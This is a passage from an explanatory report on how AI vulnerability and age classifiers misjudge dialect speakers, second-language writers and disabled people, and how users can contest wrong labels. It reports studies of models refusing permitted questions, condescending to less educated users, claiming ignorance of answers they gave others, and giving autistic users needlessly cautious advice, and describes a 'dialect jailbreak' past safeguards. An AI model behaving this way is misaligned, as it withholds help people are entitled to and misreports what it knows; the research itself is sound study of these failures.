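| E5-small | 81% | 63% |
| Radar | 35% | 34% |
| ZipPy | 74% | 85% |

The results are mixed. Desklib and Radar treated students with and without a disability almost alike, and ZipPy made more mistakes with students who had no disability. E5-small has the largest gap, but part of it may be a quirk of the sample. It recognised 37% of essays by students without a disability, which looks odd because it is higher than the figure for any other group in the same collection, including girls (17%) and boys (25%).

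The record is also crude, because a single "yes" could cover a student with dyslexia, an autistic student and a student who uses a wheelchair, whose disability may not affect their writing. No study appears to have measured how often AI-text detectors wrongly flag people with dyslexia.

### Autistic people's words for themselves

Classifiers can also misread what autistic people say about themselves. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) gave four small language models 2,121 sentences from Reddit, with the surrounding text, and asked whether each sentence was ableist towards autistic people, meaning prejudiced against them as disabled people. For comparison, two autistic graduate students labelled a random selection of the sentences, and the researchers kept the 283 on which both students fully agreed.

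Some autistic people call themselves "aspies" or "auties". The models often labelled sentences with these words as ableist, even when the writers were plainly describing themselves. But they didn't flag sentences that described autism as a deficit or an illness, which the human annotators considered anti-autistic. Showing the models 58 examples of such sentences with the human labels didn't fix this, and neither did telling a model to answer as someone who was very accepting of autistic people.

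Sabadin and colleagues describe the same double failure in content moderation. For an assistant, misreading "I'm an aspie" would be especially unfortunate, because the user is disclosing relevant information.

Some of the models' judgements were also unstable. One person had asked whether any other autistic people practised "Magick". DeepSeek's model first classified the question as harmless, but in a second run with fewer answer options, it labelled the question ableist for suggesting that "being autistic and working with magic could be difficult".

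Rizvi and colleagues report how well the models agreed with people but give no false positive rate for self-descriptions, so it isn't clear how often the models make this mistake. "Aspie" is a contentious word among autistic people, and most of the study's annotators were computing students in a Western country. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants. Their failures are still relevant because an operator may prefer a small model for a check that runs on every conversation, as Anthropic does for its helpline banner.

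### Classifiers that look for autism

Researchers have also trained classifiers to infer autism itself. For *Using #ActuallyAutistic on Twitter for Precision Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, they collected 6.5 million tweets from people who used that hashtag and from a comparison group. They hoped to offer cheap screening to people who struggle to get a diagnosis. Their classifier for single tweets was right 73% of the time.

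In July 2024 the researchers announced that they had deleted the data and the models. In *Addendum*, Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024) explain that they had never obtained explicit consent from the people whose tweets they used. They also feared that insurers could use such a model to profile people, universities and employers to screen applicants, and governments to monitor citizens. In an accompanying letter, *Ethics of the Use of Social Media as Training Data* (2024), they add that approval from an ethics board doesn't necessarily make a study ethical, and that autistic people should help design such models or lead the work.

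Jaiswal and colleagues asked other researchers to pause work on predicting autism from social media. But a later study, *Diagnosing autism spectrum disorders using a double deep Q-Network framework*, trained classifiers on a dataset of just 330 tweets.

The researchers' objection applies to assistants too, since someone who asks for help with an email hasn't agreed to an autism screening.

A classifier with 73% accuracy would also be wrong about most of the people it flagged as autistic. Suppose it is right about 73% of autistic people and 73% of everyone else, and 3% of an assistant's users are autistic. Among 10,000 users, it would correctly flag 219 autistic people and wrongly flag 2,619 others, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. Combining many messages from each user might improve on this, but the study's own labels were uncertain because they relied on a hashtag that the study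 describes as "an imperfect proxy for self-reported autism".

### Speech that software mishears

Many people talk to assistants instead of typing, and a classifier that reads text then depends on speech recognition. In the Sheffield dementia study, transcription did not seem to be the main reason for the errors with multilingual speakers, but it is a much more likely cause of errors when a disability affects speech.

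The standard measure of speech recognition accuracy is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in a correct transcript. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested eight commercial services on people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or weak. For mild dysarthria, the leading services had error rates of about 1% to 2%, roughly the same as for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service had an error rate above 51%.

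Aphasia is a difficulty with producing or understanding language, often after a stroke. *AphaVoice* (2026) cites earlier research that put word error rates for aphasic speech between 20% and 60%, with an average of 38%. A more recent comparison of four transcription systems, in *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026), found a median error rate of about 21% for the best one. All four systems also underrepresented verbs in their transcripts, which could make a speaker seem less coherent than they were.

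*What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) compared 11 systems on 3,430 recorded extracts from interviews with people who stammer. The best system had an error rate of 13.9% when measured against the words the speakers intended, leaving out repetitions. The researchers didn't test fluent speakers on the same material, so the study doesn't show how much of this error was due to stammering.

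Some individual errors are more worrying than the average. One speaker said "you're a bully", with repetitions at the start. The best system transcribed this as "you're bullied", and OpenAI's Whisper produced "your your bullet". When another speaker said "I had therapy", the best system wrote "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." A distress classifier given these transcripts could wrongly flag the first speaker as a victim of bullying or as mentioning ammunition, and would miss the second speaker's mention of therapy. The word error rate doesn't distinguish such mistakes from harmless ones, such as writing "20" for "twenty".

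Toyin and colleagues also point out that stammered speech has two legitimate transcripts, one with the repetitions and one without. The system that best preserved repetitions ranked only fifth at recovering the intended words. If an assistant's transcript keeps the repetitions, a classifier might mistake "I I want to" for agitation or confusion.

Speech recognition can also invent text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found invented content in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts. About 38% of those inventions were potentially harmful or misleading, or roughly four transcripts in a thousand. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses, and *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) reports that they are more frequent for people with aphasia and people who stammer. At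 least some of these errors can be fixed. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version whose developers found no harmful inventions when they ran it on the problem recordings from people with aphasia, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

These transcript error rates don't translate directly into false positive rates for a vulnerability classifier. A classifier might make the same decision despite a few garbled words, or a single wrong word might change it.

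### Why these groups are hard to study

None of these studies gives separate error rates for people with an intellectual disability or psychosis, for deaf people who write in a second language, or for people who use communication aids. Findings about other groups may not apply to them. For example, a deaf person whose first language is a sign language may make some of the same grammatical choices as other second-language writers, but a classifier may not make the same errors with both. Someone who selects each word with a communication aid may write very short messages because every word takes effort.

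Disability is rarely recorded. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) identified only two public essay collections with demographic information about students, and used the larger one, which includes disability status. Diagnosis is also uneven. Chambers and Kelley cite an estimate that 80% of autistic women were still undiagnosed at 18, so a comparison group of supposedly non-autistic writers will usually include some autistic ones.

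Recording whether users are disabled would help researchers measure errors, but an assistant that sees the record may behave differently. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four language models give feedback on the same 600 school essays with different descriptions of the student. When the description mentioned a learning disability, the models tended to praise more and offer less substantive criticism. Wording typical of this feedback also became more common with girls' names and names associated with non-white students, even though the prompt mentioned no disability. These effects were small and inconsistent.

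People with the same disability can communicate very differently. An average for dysarthria would combine speakers whose speech software recognizes almost perfectly with speakers whose speech it barely recognizes. Researchers have described autistic language as repetitive and clichéd, but also as idiosyncratic and full of invented words. A classifier could misread both kinds of writer for opposite reasons, but testing this would require splitting a study into smaller groups with few people in each.

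Some people also change how they write because they expect to be misread. Rizvi describes deliberately using simpler language to sound more "human" in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025). A researcher who tested only the finished text might find no error and miss the extra work the writer did to avoid one.

A disability can be both what a classifier is meant to detect and the reason it makes mistakes. Missing verbs may be a sign of aphasia, whereas dialect grammar is not evidence of illness, so a higher estimate of illness based on dialect is an error. If a man who has had a stroke asks which painkiller he can take, his medical history could make some answers dangerous, and his writing is a real clue to that history. But the same sentences could cause a classifier to mislabel him as confused or as a child. If he asks about train times, his aphasia probably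 doesn't make him vulnerable.

A diagnosis is therefore not enough to decide whether a flag was right. One autistic user quoted by Ma and colleagues had typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and reported that ChatGPT helped. A distress flag would have been correct, but a reply that offered only a helpline number might have been useless. Mistakes in the other direction are also possible. The researchers warn that ChatGPT can reinforce delusional thinking by agreeing too readily, though the posts they quote are mostly about self-diagnosis. To count either kind of error properly, researchers would need to know each person's condition and what that person needed from the answer.

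## Would an adaptive assistant make the same errors?

Most of the classifiers that misread dialect speakers, second-language speakers and disabled people do one narrow job, and many are older or smaller than the models behind today's assistants. An assistant that adapts to its users would repeat the classifiers' errors if it detected a person's writing style, linked that style to youth, distress or another vulnerability, and treated the person differently because of that link.

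The evidence for these steps is uneven. Current models detect users' communication style, and it changes their answers, though often only slightly. Very few studies have tested whether the models infer vulnerability from it. Several experiments suggest that an assistant could give some people too little protection rather than too much.

### Noticing how someone writes

Models are poor at identifying a writer's group from dialect alone. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) expanded 501 requests for advice on health, pay and the law into 14.8 million prompts that signalled the user's race or gender in different ways. They asked three models to guess the user's race. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 guessed correctly 99.3% of the time. When the only clue was African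 American English, it guessed "Black" 9.7% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so 14.5% of the time, and OLMo2-7B never did.

A low figure isn't necessarily a failure, because not everyone who uses the dialect is Black. But the models do little better with first languages. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) asked models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families to guess authors' native languages from the titles and abstracts of their papers. The models often answered American or British English and almost never identified the other languages, despite instructions not to choose English without strong evidence. Versions trained for the task didn't lean towards English in this way, so the titles and abstracts did contain usable clues.

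A model can react to a style without naming the group that uses it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight models favoured Standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English. The dialect's grammar triggered this preference more strongly than its other features did.

Larger models seem at least as sensitive as small ones to signs of second-language writing. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated emails by native and second-language writers of Japanese. All six rated the second-language writers lower on fluency, social status and solidarity (roughly, how close the rater feels to the writer). On fluency, GPT-5.4 penalized them nearly as much as human raters did. The smallest models penalized them least.

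In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) measured how weaker English affects the help people get. They took real chatbot requests written in Chinese and had a language model translate each into English at several levels of skill. They then gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open-weight models. The models seldom copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but their replies did mirror poor vocabulary and organisation.

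Improving one aspect of a prompt's fluency by one point on a four-point scale raised the answer's quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Going from the worst level to the best would therefore add at most about 0.4 points for each aspect, though a writer with several weaknesses could lose more. Part of the gap may come from vague requests, which would get worse answers from anybody, because one aspect of fluency was how well the prompt developed its ideas. The quality scores came from a language model and agreed only moderately with human ratings.

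### Connecting the style with vulnerability

A model that detects unfamiliar English still has to interpret it, and the best-known tests of how models do this concern the writer's character. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that language models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named the group but judged them negatively when only dialect implied it. The contrast was especially strong in newer models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4.

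Models usually make such judgements when asked. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), researchers asked three models to rate writers' traits from their tweets. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever refused. Llama 3.1 8B often refused when rating tweets one at a time, but at similar rates for Standard American English (39%) and African American English (42%).

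Low status and bad character are different from vulnerability, though. A model that rates a writer lower on status or character might become more protective or just less helpful.

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tests whether models that accept spoken questions adapt their answers to the speaker. When the voice was the only clue to age, no model adapted successfully to both children and adults. Instead, speech shifted answers towards those suited to a child, whoever was speaking. The models made little use of what the voice revealed about the speaker, so they probably weren't mistaking particular adults for children. But adults could still get more child-oriented answers by speaking than by typing.

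#### Eating disorders that users don't mention

The clearest test of whether models recognise unstated vulnerability is *Safer for Whom?* (2026) by Wang, Chu and colleagues. They put 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum to three open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B, first alone and then after each of 16 short biographies. The biographies varied the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height), and 70% of them also signalled an eating disorder. Anthropic's Claude scored the replies for seven kinds of risk, such as encouraging disordered habits or helping someone hide symptoms.

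High-risk replies were about twice as common when the models saw only the question, although the questions often contained the forum's jargon and other hints. Biographies that signalled an eating disorder raised average safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100. The models rarely refused outright, so the improvement came from better answers.

The models also protected some users more than others. Replies from Gemma and GLM scored about 15 points higher for users with a low BMI than for users with a high BMI, and replies from Qwen scored 25 points higher. Women got safer replies than men, and white users got safer replies than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally below five points. Wang and colleagues think the models may rely on a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women.

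Part of the BMI gap might be justified, since dieting is more dangerous for someone who is already very thin, but that can't explain the gaps by race. The scores are also imperfect. A clinician who checked a sample agreed with Claude's exact rating 74% of the time, and Claude was more often too lenient than too strict.

The experiment varied what the models knew about users, not how the users wrote. Every question came from a forum for people at risk, so the results cover failures to protect people, not how often the models would needlessly caution a healthy person about diet. The models often missed vulnerability in real messages from people in trouble, so they may be less likely than feared to infer it from Tigist's grammar.

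### Changing the answer

The best-known evidence that models treat people differently comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). The study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. Each question followed a short biography of the user, and the biographies differed in education, English proficiency and country of origin. For comparison, the models also answered the questions without a biography.

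All three models were significantly less accurate on the misconception questions for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers. The drops on the science questions were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant for less educated users. The biggest drop overall was for users described as both less educated and non-native speakers.

Country mattered less for educated users. Claude did worse for those from Iran on both sets of questions but better than its baseline for those from China, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences by country.

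Refusals were mostly a problem with Claude.

| Model | Refused, no biography | Refused, less educated non-native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users. Claude told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It sometimes said it was holding back to avoid misleading the user, even though it gave other users the correct answer. This resembles the paternalism that opponents of inferring vulnerability object to.

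All three models are now far out of date, and nobody appears to have rerun the experiment on current ones. *Who's Asking?* (2025) comes closest to a retest. It tested models on factual questions with and without a description of the person asking. In 868 of the failures it analysed, a model claimed not to know an answer it had given without the description. In another 229, the model withheld the answer because of the intent it inferred from the person asking. One model wouldn't answer a retiree's question about Parkinson's disease because it treated the question as a request for medical advice.

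Both experiments gave the models a description of the user. Tigist doesn't describe herself, and Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of a description is a poor guide to the effect of her writing style. They compared how race changed the models' advice when the prompt signalled it through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two of these signals changed the advice in opposite directions. The effects of dialect were the least similar to those of the other signals.

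Style can also change an assistant's answer even when the assistant makes no guess about the user. OLMo2-7B never inferred that someone writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it did the other two models' advice. Depending on the task, the average outcome for dialect prompts ranged from 8% lower to 8% higher than for the same prompts in Standard American English. Forbidding an assistant to guess about its users therefore might not stop it from answering them differently.

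### Stating an identity and sounding like it

Haq and Saldías tested directly whether models respond to what users say about themselves or to how they write. They gave Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B 2,219 unfinished sentences based on Wikipedia articles about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence reply to each. In three versions of the task, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked in sales. In the other three, he did not describe himself, and the instruction was in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or Standard American English.

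Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come only from Gemma. The table gives the approximate share of replies in which Gemma evaded the task, based on the researchers' counts.

| What the user did | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| Said he was Black | 29% |
| Said he was white or Singaporean (average) | 19% |
| Wrote in African American English | 5.3% |
| Wrote in Standard American English | 4.3% |
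| Wrote in Singlish | 0.7% |

Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets a user past the model's safeguards. But the large drop is between users who described themselves and users who didn't. Compared with a baseline user who wrote in Standard American English and gave no description, a speaker of African American English got slightly more evasive replies. Only Singlish speakers did better than that baseline, and the researchers tested just one wording of the Singlish instruction.

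It's also unclear whether the safeguards contributed much to this. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The others included requests for the full prompt, which could mean that the personal description led the model to misinterpret the task.

Dialect also made the replies slightly more negative about their subjects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference from the white profile was 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish. In one example, the models told dialect users plainly that a politician had a corruption conviction, a reply many adults would prefer to the vaguer ones about legal trouble that the models gave users who had stated their race.

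The researchers' explanation is that safety training teaches models to react to explicit words, such as the name of a racial group, and that dialect lacks those words. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) fits part of this explanation, since it reports stronger bias when prompts state an identity than when they only hint at it. If the same were true of vulnerability, an assistant might respond carefully to suicidal intent expressed in standard language but miss the same thought in dialect. The dialect speaker would then be under-protected rather than over-restricted. Haq and Saldías didn't test this, because their prompts contained encyclopaedia sentences rather than messages from people in trouble.

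#### Filters that err in opposite directions

A study of safety filters for image generators offers more direct evidence that dialect can reduce protection. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 image requests in five varieties of English and compared how several filters treated each version.

One open filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 16% of harmless requests in Standard American English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English, but only 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial filter, almost never flagged harmless requests in Standard American English, but it caught only 30% of the harmful ones. It caught slightly fewer when the same requests were in African American English (27%) or Jamaican English (25%).

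Speakers of African American English would therefore face more false alarms with one filter and more missed harm with the other. Nobody can predict from the dialect alone which error an assistant will make. The two errors also may not often affect the same people within a single system. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open filters in eleven languages and found only one filter that both over-flagged and under-protected the same language.

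Kim and colleagues also added random typing errors to the standard requests, changing them about as much as the dialects did. The typos didn't have the same effect, which suggests that the filters react to dialect specifically, not to unfamiliar text in general. Retraining NSFW-T on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the gap, but the researchers doubt that anyone could collect enough safety data for less-documented dialects.

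### Age groups in real conversations

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1 and two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. A language model labelled each user message by the kind of vulnerability it expressed, such as distress or a request for help, and each reply by type, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers used these labels to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply.

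The study included only adults, so it can't show how the chatbots treat children. It divided each chatbot's users into three age groups, which for GPT-4.1 were 27 and under, 28 to 36, and over 36. When users asked GPT-4.1 for help, the middle group got advice 28 percentage points less often than the youngest, and the oldest got it 30 points more often than the middle group. The youngest and oldest groups therefore got advice at almost the same rate, which isn't what one would expect from a chatbot that is more protective of people who seem younger.

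Users reported their own ages, so nobody knows what GPT-4.1 had inferred about them. The groups may simply have asked for different things. Chu and colleagues call their comparisons exploratory, and they did not compare users by dialect, first language or disability.

### Why more capable models might do better

The best reason to expect fewer errors is that a capable model can use the rest of the conversation. Older classifiers often judged a single tweet or essay, but an assistant can work out from context that "this life of nights" refers to a job. If Tigist later mentions her payslip or her grown-up son, those facts are much better evidence of her age than her grammar is. A model that weighs evidence sensibly should rely less on style as such facts accumulate.

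Some results support this. Explicit signals of an eating disorder changed the models' answers much more than the hints in the questions did. Zhang and colleagues built their detector of minors to work from the dialogue alone, without account records or device data. Giving it relevant context more than halved its wrong flags.

GPT-5.2, the most capable model in Tonneau and colleagues' study, was also fairly steady. They estimated how much a prompt's reading level, measured in US school grades, affected yes-or-no advice about seeing a doctor or whether an employer was breaking the law. A one-grade difference changed GPT-5.2's chance of answering "yes" by 0.5 percentage points or less. For the two smaller models, it changed the chance of a "yes" on the legal questions by 2.3 and 3.7 points. GPT-5.2's salary suggestions still rose by about $250 for each grade the reading level dropped.

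### Why they might not

The best reason for doubt is that an estimate can be perfectly accurate and still produce unequal errors. Suppose 1,000 users write in short sentences with missing words and reveal nothing else about themselves. 300 are children, and 700 are adults who learned English late. The best possible estimate gives each user a 30% chance of being a child. If the assistant applies teenage settings whenever that chance is at least 20%, all 700 adults get them, while adults who write fluent English mostly don't. A more capable model couldn't do better without more information.

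Long conversations can supply that information, but many people ask one question and leave. Tigist needs the assistant to ask a follow-up question, and an assistant may stop asking them over time. Chu and colleagues took their GPT-4.1 conversations from an earlier study by Hwang and colleagues, in which 110 people talked to the model once a week for four weeks. The estimated chance of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week when users expressed distress that came from within, such as hopelessness, and by about 6 points a week when other people or events caused the distress. A simpler analysis of the raw counts confirmed the decline only for distress with an outside cause.

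After messages about distress with an outside cause, GPT-4.1 also asked fewer follow-up questions of users with high levels of depression, anxiety and loneliness, who might need them most. These users got follow-up questions 27 percentage points less often than other users. This comparison is also exploratory.

Greater capability doesn't reliably remove bias. In the Japanese study, the smallest models penalised second-language writers least. Haq and Saldías cite tests by Bai and colleagues in which larger models tended to show more implicit bias than smaller ones. The explanations that models gave for their ratings in the Japanese study rarely referred to the writer's competence, so an operator who read only the explanations could easily miss the bias.

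The optimistic argument is strongest for an assistant that can draw on a long conversation and asks when it is unsure, and weakest for a small classifier that scans every message and acts before the user has said much. Companies may well use both in the same product, so the classifier could move an adult user's account to teenage settings even while the assistant interprets her correctly.

### No test of a deployed classifier by group

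No published study appears to have tested a vulnerability classifier in use on an assistant and compared its errors by dialect, first language or disability. Kim and colleagues tested a commercial filter by dialect, but it screens for harmful content, not vulnerable people. The Sheffield dementia tool screens for a vulnerable group, but it isn't part of an assistant. Stewart and colleagues tested age estimation from speech using only American English recordings and reported no results by accent or speech difference.

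Tests of the underlying models don't show whether an adaptive assistant would make the same errors. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's developer API, and they warn that the consumer product may behave differently because of its own instructions and filters. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised assistants affect people over time, covers only facts that users had stated and calls the effect of inferred traits "an important gap".

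Outsiders could test a live assistant by sending it matched pairs of messages, but they would see only the replies and any change to the account. The companies that run assistants can also see the underlying scores, so they could run the same comparison on their own classifiers and publish the error rates.

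## What a wrong label costs and how a user can contest it

Even a good classifier will mistake some adults for children and some children for adults. The harm depends on what the assistant does next and on whether the person affected can discover and correct the error.

### An adult in ChatGPT for Teens

Suppose Tigist uses ChatGPT, and its age prediction has just moved her to the teenage version. She keeps her account and can still use it for most things. OpenAI lists the topics that this version handles with extra care: graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. These limits would probably affect a crime novelist more than Tigist. Medicines aren't on the list, so the move alone might not stop her from getting an answer about her tablets.

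Some of the changes would just be odd for her. If she seemed to be taking a shortcut on homework for her evening class, ChatGPT could suggest Study mode, which offers hints and questions instead of answers. She could get round this, because students can choose "Show me the answer", according to *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. But she couldn't turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content.

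Tigist would learn of the change from an email and a prompt in ChatGPT asking her to verify her age. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, this prompt replaces the introduction that teenagers normally see. Her settings would also show whether ChatGPT treats her as under 18, though she couldn't edit her date of birth there. Nothing in the help pages mentions telling users which signals led to the change, so she might never learn whether it was her night work, her teacher or her English.

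OpenAI lets users verify their age at any time if a new prediction moved them out of the adult version. Everyone else, including adults who started in the teenage version, has to check whether their account offers the option. The help page warns that a fault in the mobile apps shows the option to people who can't use it. In January 2026 OpenAI had promised that wrongly placed users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age.

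### Who can get out

Persona, an outside company, carries out the check. Depending on the country, it asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. The document must be valid and show the person's full name, date of birth and a clear photo. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never the images. After a successful check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so the user shouldn't have to repeat it. An adult with a passport and a working camera may lose only a few minutes to the mistake.

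A wrong label does more harm if the age check fails. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, the teenage protections may then stay in place, and users who run out of attempts have to contact support. The error messages are easy to confuse. "Please try again later" can mean that the user cancelled the check, while "Please contact support" can mean that no attempts are left. A person with aphasia, or one who reads English slowly, could easily give up.

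In Italy, ChatGPT also requires users to verify their age by a deadline. Someone whose account OpenAI deactivated for missing it can regain access through a check run by Stripe. But that check doesn't change the account's age category, so an adult who is also stuck in the teenage version has to verify again with Persona.

Ambrose points out that not all adults have government identity documents and that the accuracy of face scans varies with image quality. Where Persona accepts a selfie by itself, people without documents can use one to prove their age, but only if the software estimates that they are old enough. An adult whose age it underestimates needs a document. The people most likely to be unable to prove their age are therefore those who have no valid document and whose face looks young or is misread.

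Disability can make the check itself difficult. Seamus, the low-vision user whose Claude account Anthropic paused, wanted to avoid a face scan by Yoti, another checking company. The alternative was to use the Yoti app to scan a code shown on a second device. Seamus had only a school laptop available and expected Claude to be blocked on it. Claude worked there, and Seamus could see just well enough to line up the phone's camera. This is one person's experience with a different company's product, but someone with less sight or no second device could have failed at the same step.

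Other adults could pass the check but refuse to take it. TechRadar quotes a ChatGPT user who said they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. The user understood the reason for the check but wanted "a less invasive way".

Unequal access to a correction makes unequal errors worse. In the earlier worked example, the classifier wrongly flagged 1,960 people in group A and 4,900 in group B. Suppose that 90% of those in group A get the label corrected, but only 40% in group B do. That leaves 196 people wrongly restricted in group A and 2,940 in group B. Group B's total was 2.5 times group A's before corrections and is 15 times as large afterward, although the classifier hasn't changed. The 90% and 40% are invented, and OpenAI's help pages give no real completion rates.

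### When the account closes

Claude has no teenage version, so an adult mistaken for a minor can lose access to it entirely. Anthropic lists use by under-18s among its reasons for banning accounts. An adult who wants to contest the ban has to log in with the banned account and fill in an appeal form.

Some users can prove their age before a ban. According to the Miami Herald, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar wrote on X that the checks in the company's new privacy policy are for a "small subset of users" whose accounts it has flagged but not banned. The check lets them appeal the flag, and can involve a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a scan of the face's geometry. If the document doesn't pass, the user can try again, and can contact Anthropic after running out of attempts.

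A ban can also cut people off from their past work. Anthropic lets people banned for breaking its Usage Policy log in to export their data or delete their account. But it lists under-18 use as a separate ground for a ban, so it's unclear whether an adult banned after being mistaken for a minor can do the same.

Someone wrongly shut out of the Claude app because of an app store's mistake may have to dispute it with Apple or Google, since Anthropic can't see or change the store's account information.

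An adult mistaken for a minor loses far more if they lose access to Claude than if they lose role play in ChatGPT, but they may need to show a passport to correct the mistake in either case.

### Advice that changes without notice

Users can at least notice a restriction or closure. A label can also change an assistant's advice, and then they may see only a reasonable-sounding answer.

The best evidence of this comes from research on autism. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 responses from six language models. They wrote a dilemma with two options for each of 12 documented stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted or uninterested in romance, and had the models produce 120 variations of each dilemma. In one, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest.

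Each model answered every variation ten times under each of four conditions. The user said they were autistic, said they had the stereotypical trait, said they had the opposite trait, or said none of these things. Comparing the answers for the two trait conditions showed whether a dilemma tested the stereotype. For example, models should be more likely to advise staying home to a user who says they are introverted than to one who says they are extroverted. The dilemmas passed this check for 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

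Saying "I am autistic" significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations, mostly towards caution. The biggest changes concerned social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline 15.5% of the time when they didn't mention autism and 74.4% of the time when they did. On average across the six models, advice to decline became about 2.4 times as common. For Qwen3, the least affected model on these questions, it became about 1.7 times as common.

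The models also steered users who disclosed that they were autistic towards familiar choices. DeepSeek-V3 was nearly four times as likely to recommend a familiar option, such as rewatching a favourite film, over a new one. Five of the six models more often advised against going on a date, and five more often advised against confronting someone, though this effect was weaker. Disclosure made little difference to advice about honesty or about whether the user was clever enough for a task.

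Wohn and colleagues conclude that stereotypes alone don't explain the shift in the models' responses to autistic users. If they did, the dilemmas most affected by stating a stereotypical trait would also have been the ones most affected by stating autism. But the average correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model. The word "autistic" may partly work as a general signal to be careful.

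#### Supportive or infantilising

More cautious advice isn't necessarily worse. A tired autistic person may be better off staying home, and a user who mentions autism presumably wants it to affect the answer. The researchers interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States to learn how they viewed the changes. The interviewer was also autistic.

The interviewees disagreed about the assistants' caution. One "really appreciated" it and didn't want an assistant to push them into something that would lead to burnout. Another said of the advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." One participant was furious at a model's advice against asking someone out, while another thought it made some sense in that situation. Some people found the caution helpful in one example and patronising in another.

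Despite their criticisms, most said they would tell an assistant about their autism if they wanted advice about other people, and only one said they wouldn't.

Participants thought the models looked biased when they saw bar charts of how often the advice changed, but the same advice seemed more reasonable when they read the models' explanations. One participant had expected condescending reasoning and was surprised to read about the autistic person's comfort. But a plausible explanation is weak evidence of fair treatment, because models can leave out what influenced them, as the loan experiments showed. Someone who read a single sensible, kind reply could not tell that the advice to stay home had become five times as common.

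#### What this means for inferred labels

Wohn and colleagues tested how models respond when told that a user is autistic, not whether models infer it from the user's writing, and all six models are now old. The study also made the models choose between two options, which may exaggerate the effect, because an open-ended answer can include the case for both. So the results don't show that a current assistant would guess that a blunt writer is autistic, or would then give that writer more cautious advice.

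They do suggest what might happen if a product stored such a guess. If an assistant saves "user may be autistic" in its memory and reads the note before each reply, it is in much the same position as if the user had told it so, and the effect could be similar even if the guess is wrong.

The user would also have fewer defences. One interviewee suggested asking the same question with and without mentioning autism, then comparing the answers. That only works for people who know about the label and can remove it, and no one tells users when an assistant has become more cautious in its advice about their relationships.

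### The cost of missing someone

A missed flag is even harder for the user to notice. A child misclassified as an adult gets no email about it and may welcome the error. Parents who think the teenage protections are on won't know that anything needs correcting.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's age prediction by registering accounts as adults and using them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to predict an age. In the meantime, users get some added protection, but less than in ChatGPT for Teens.

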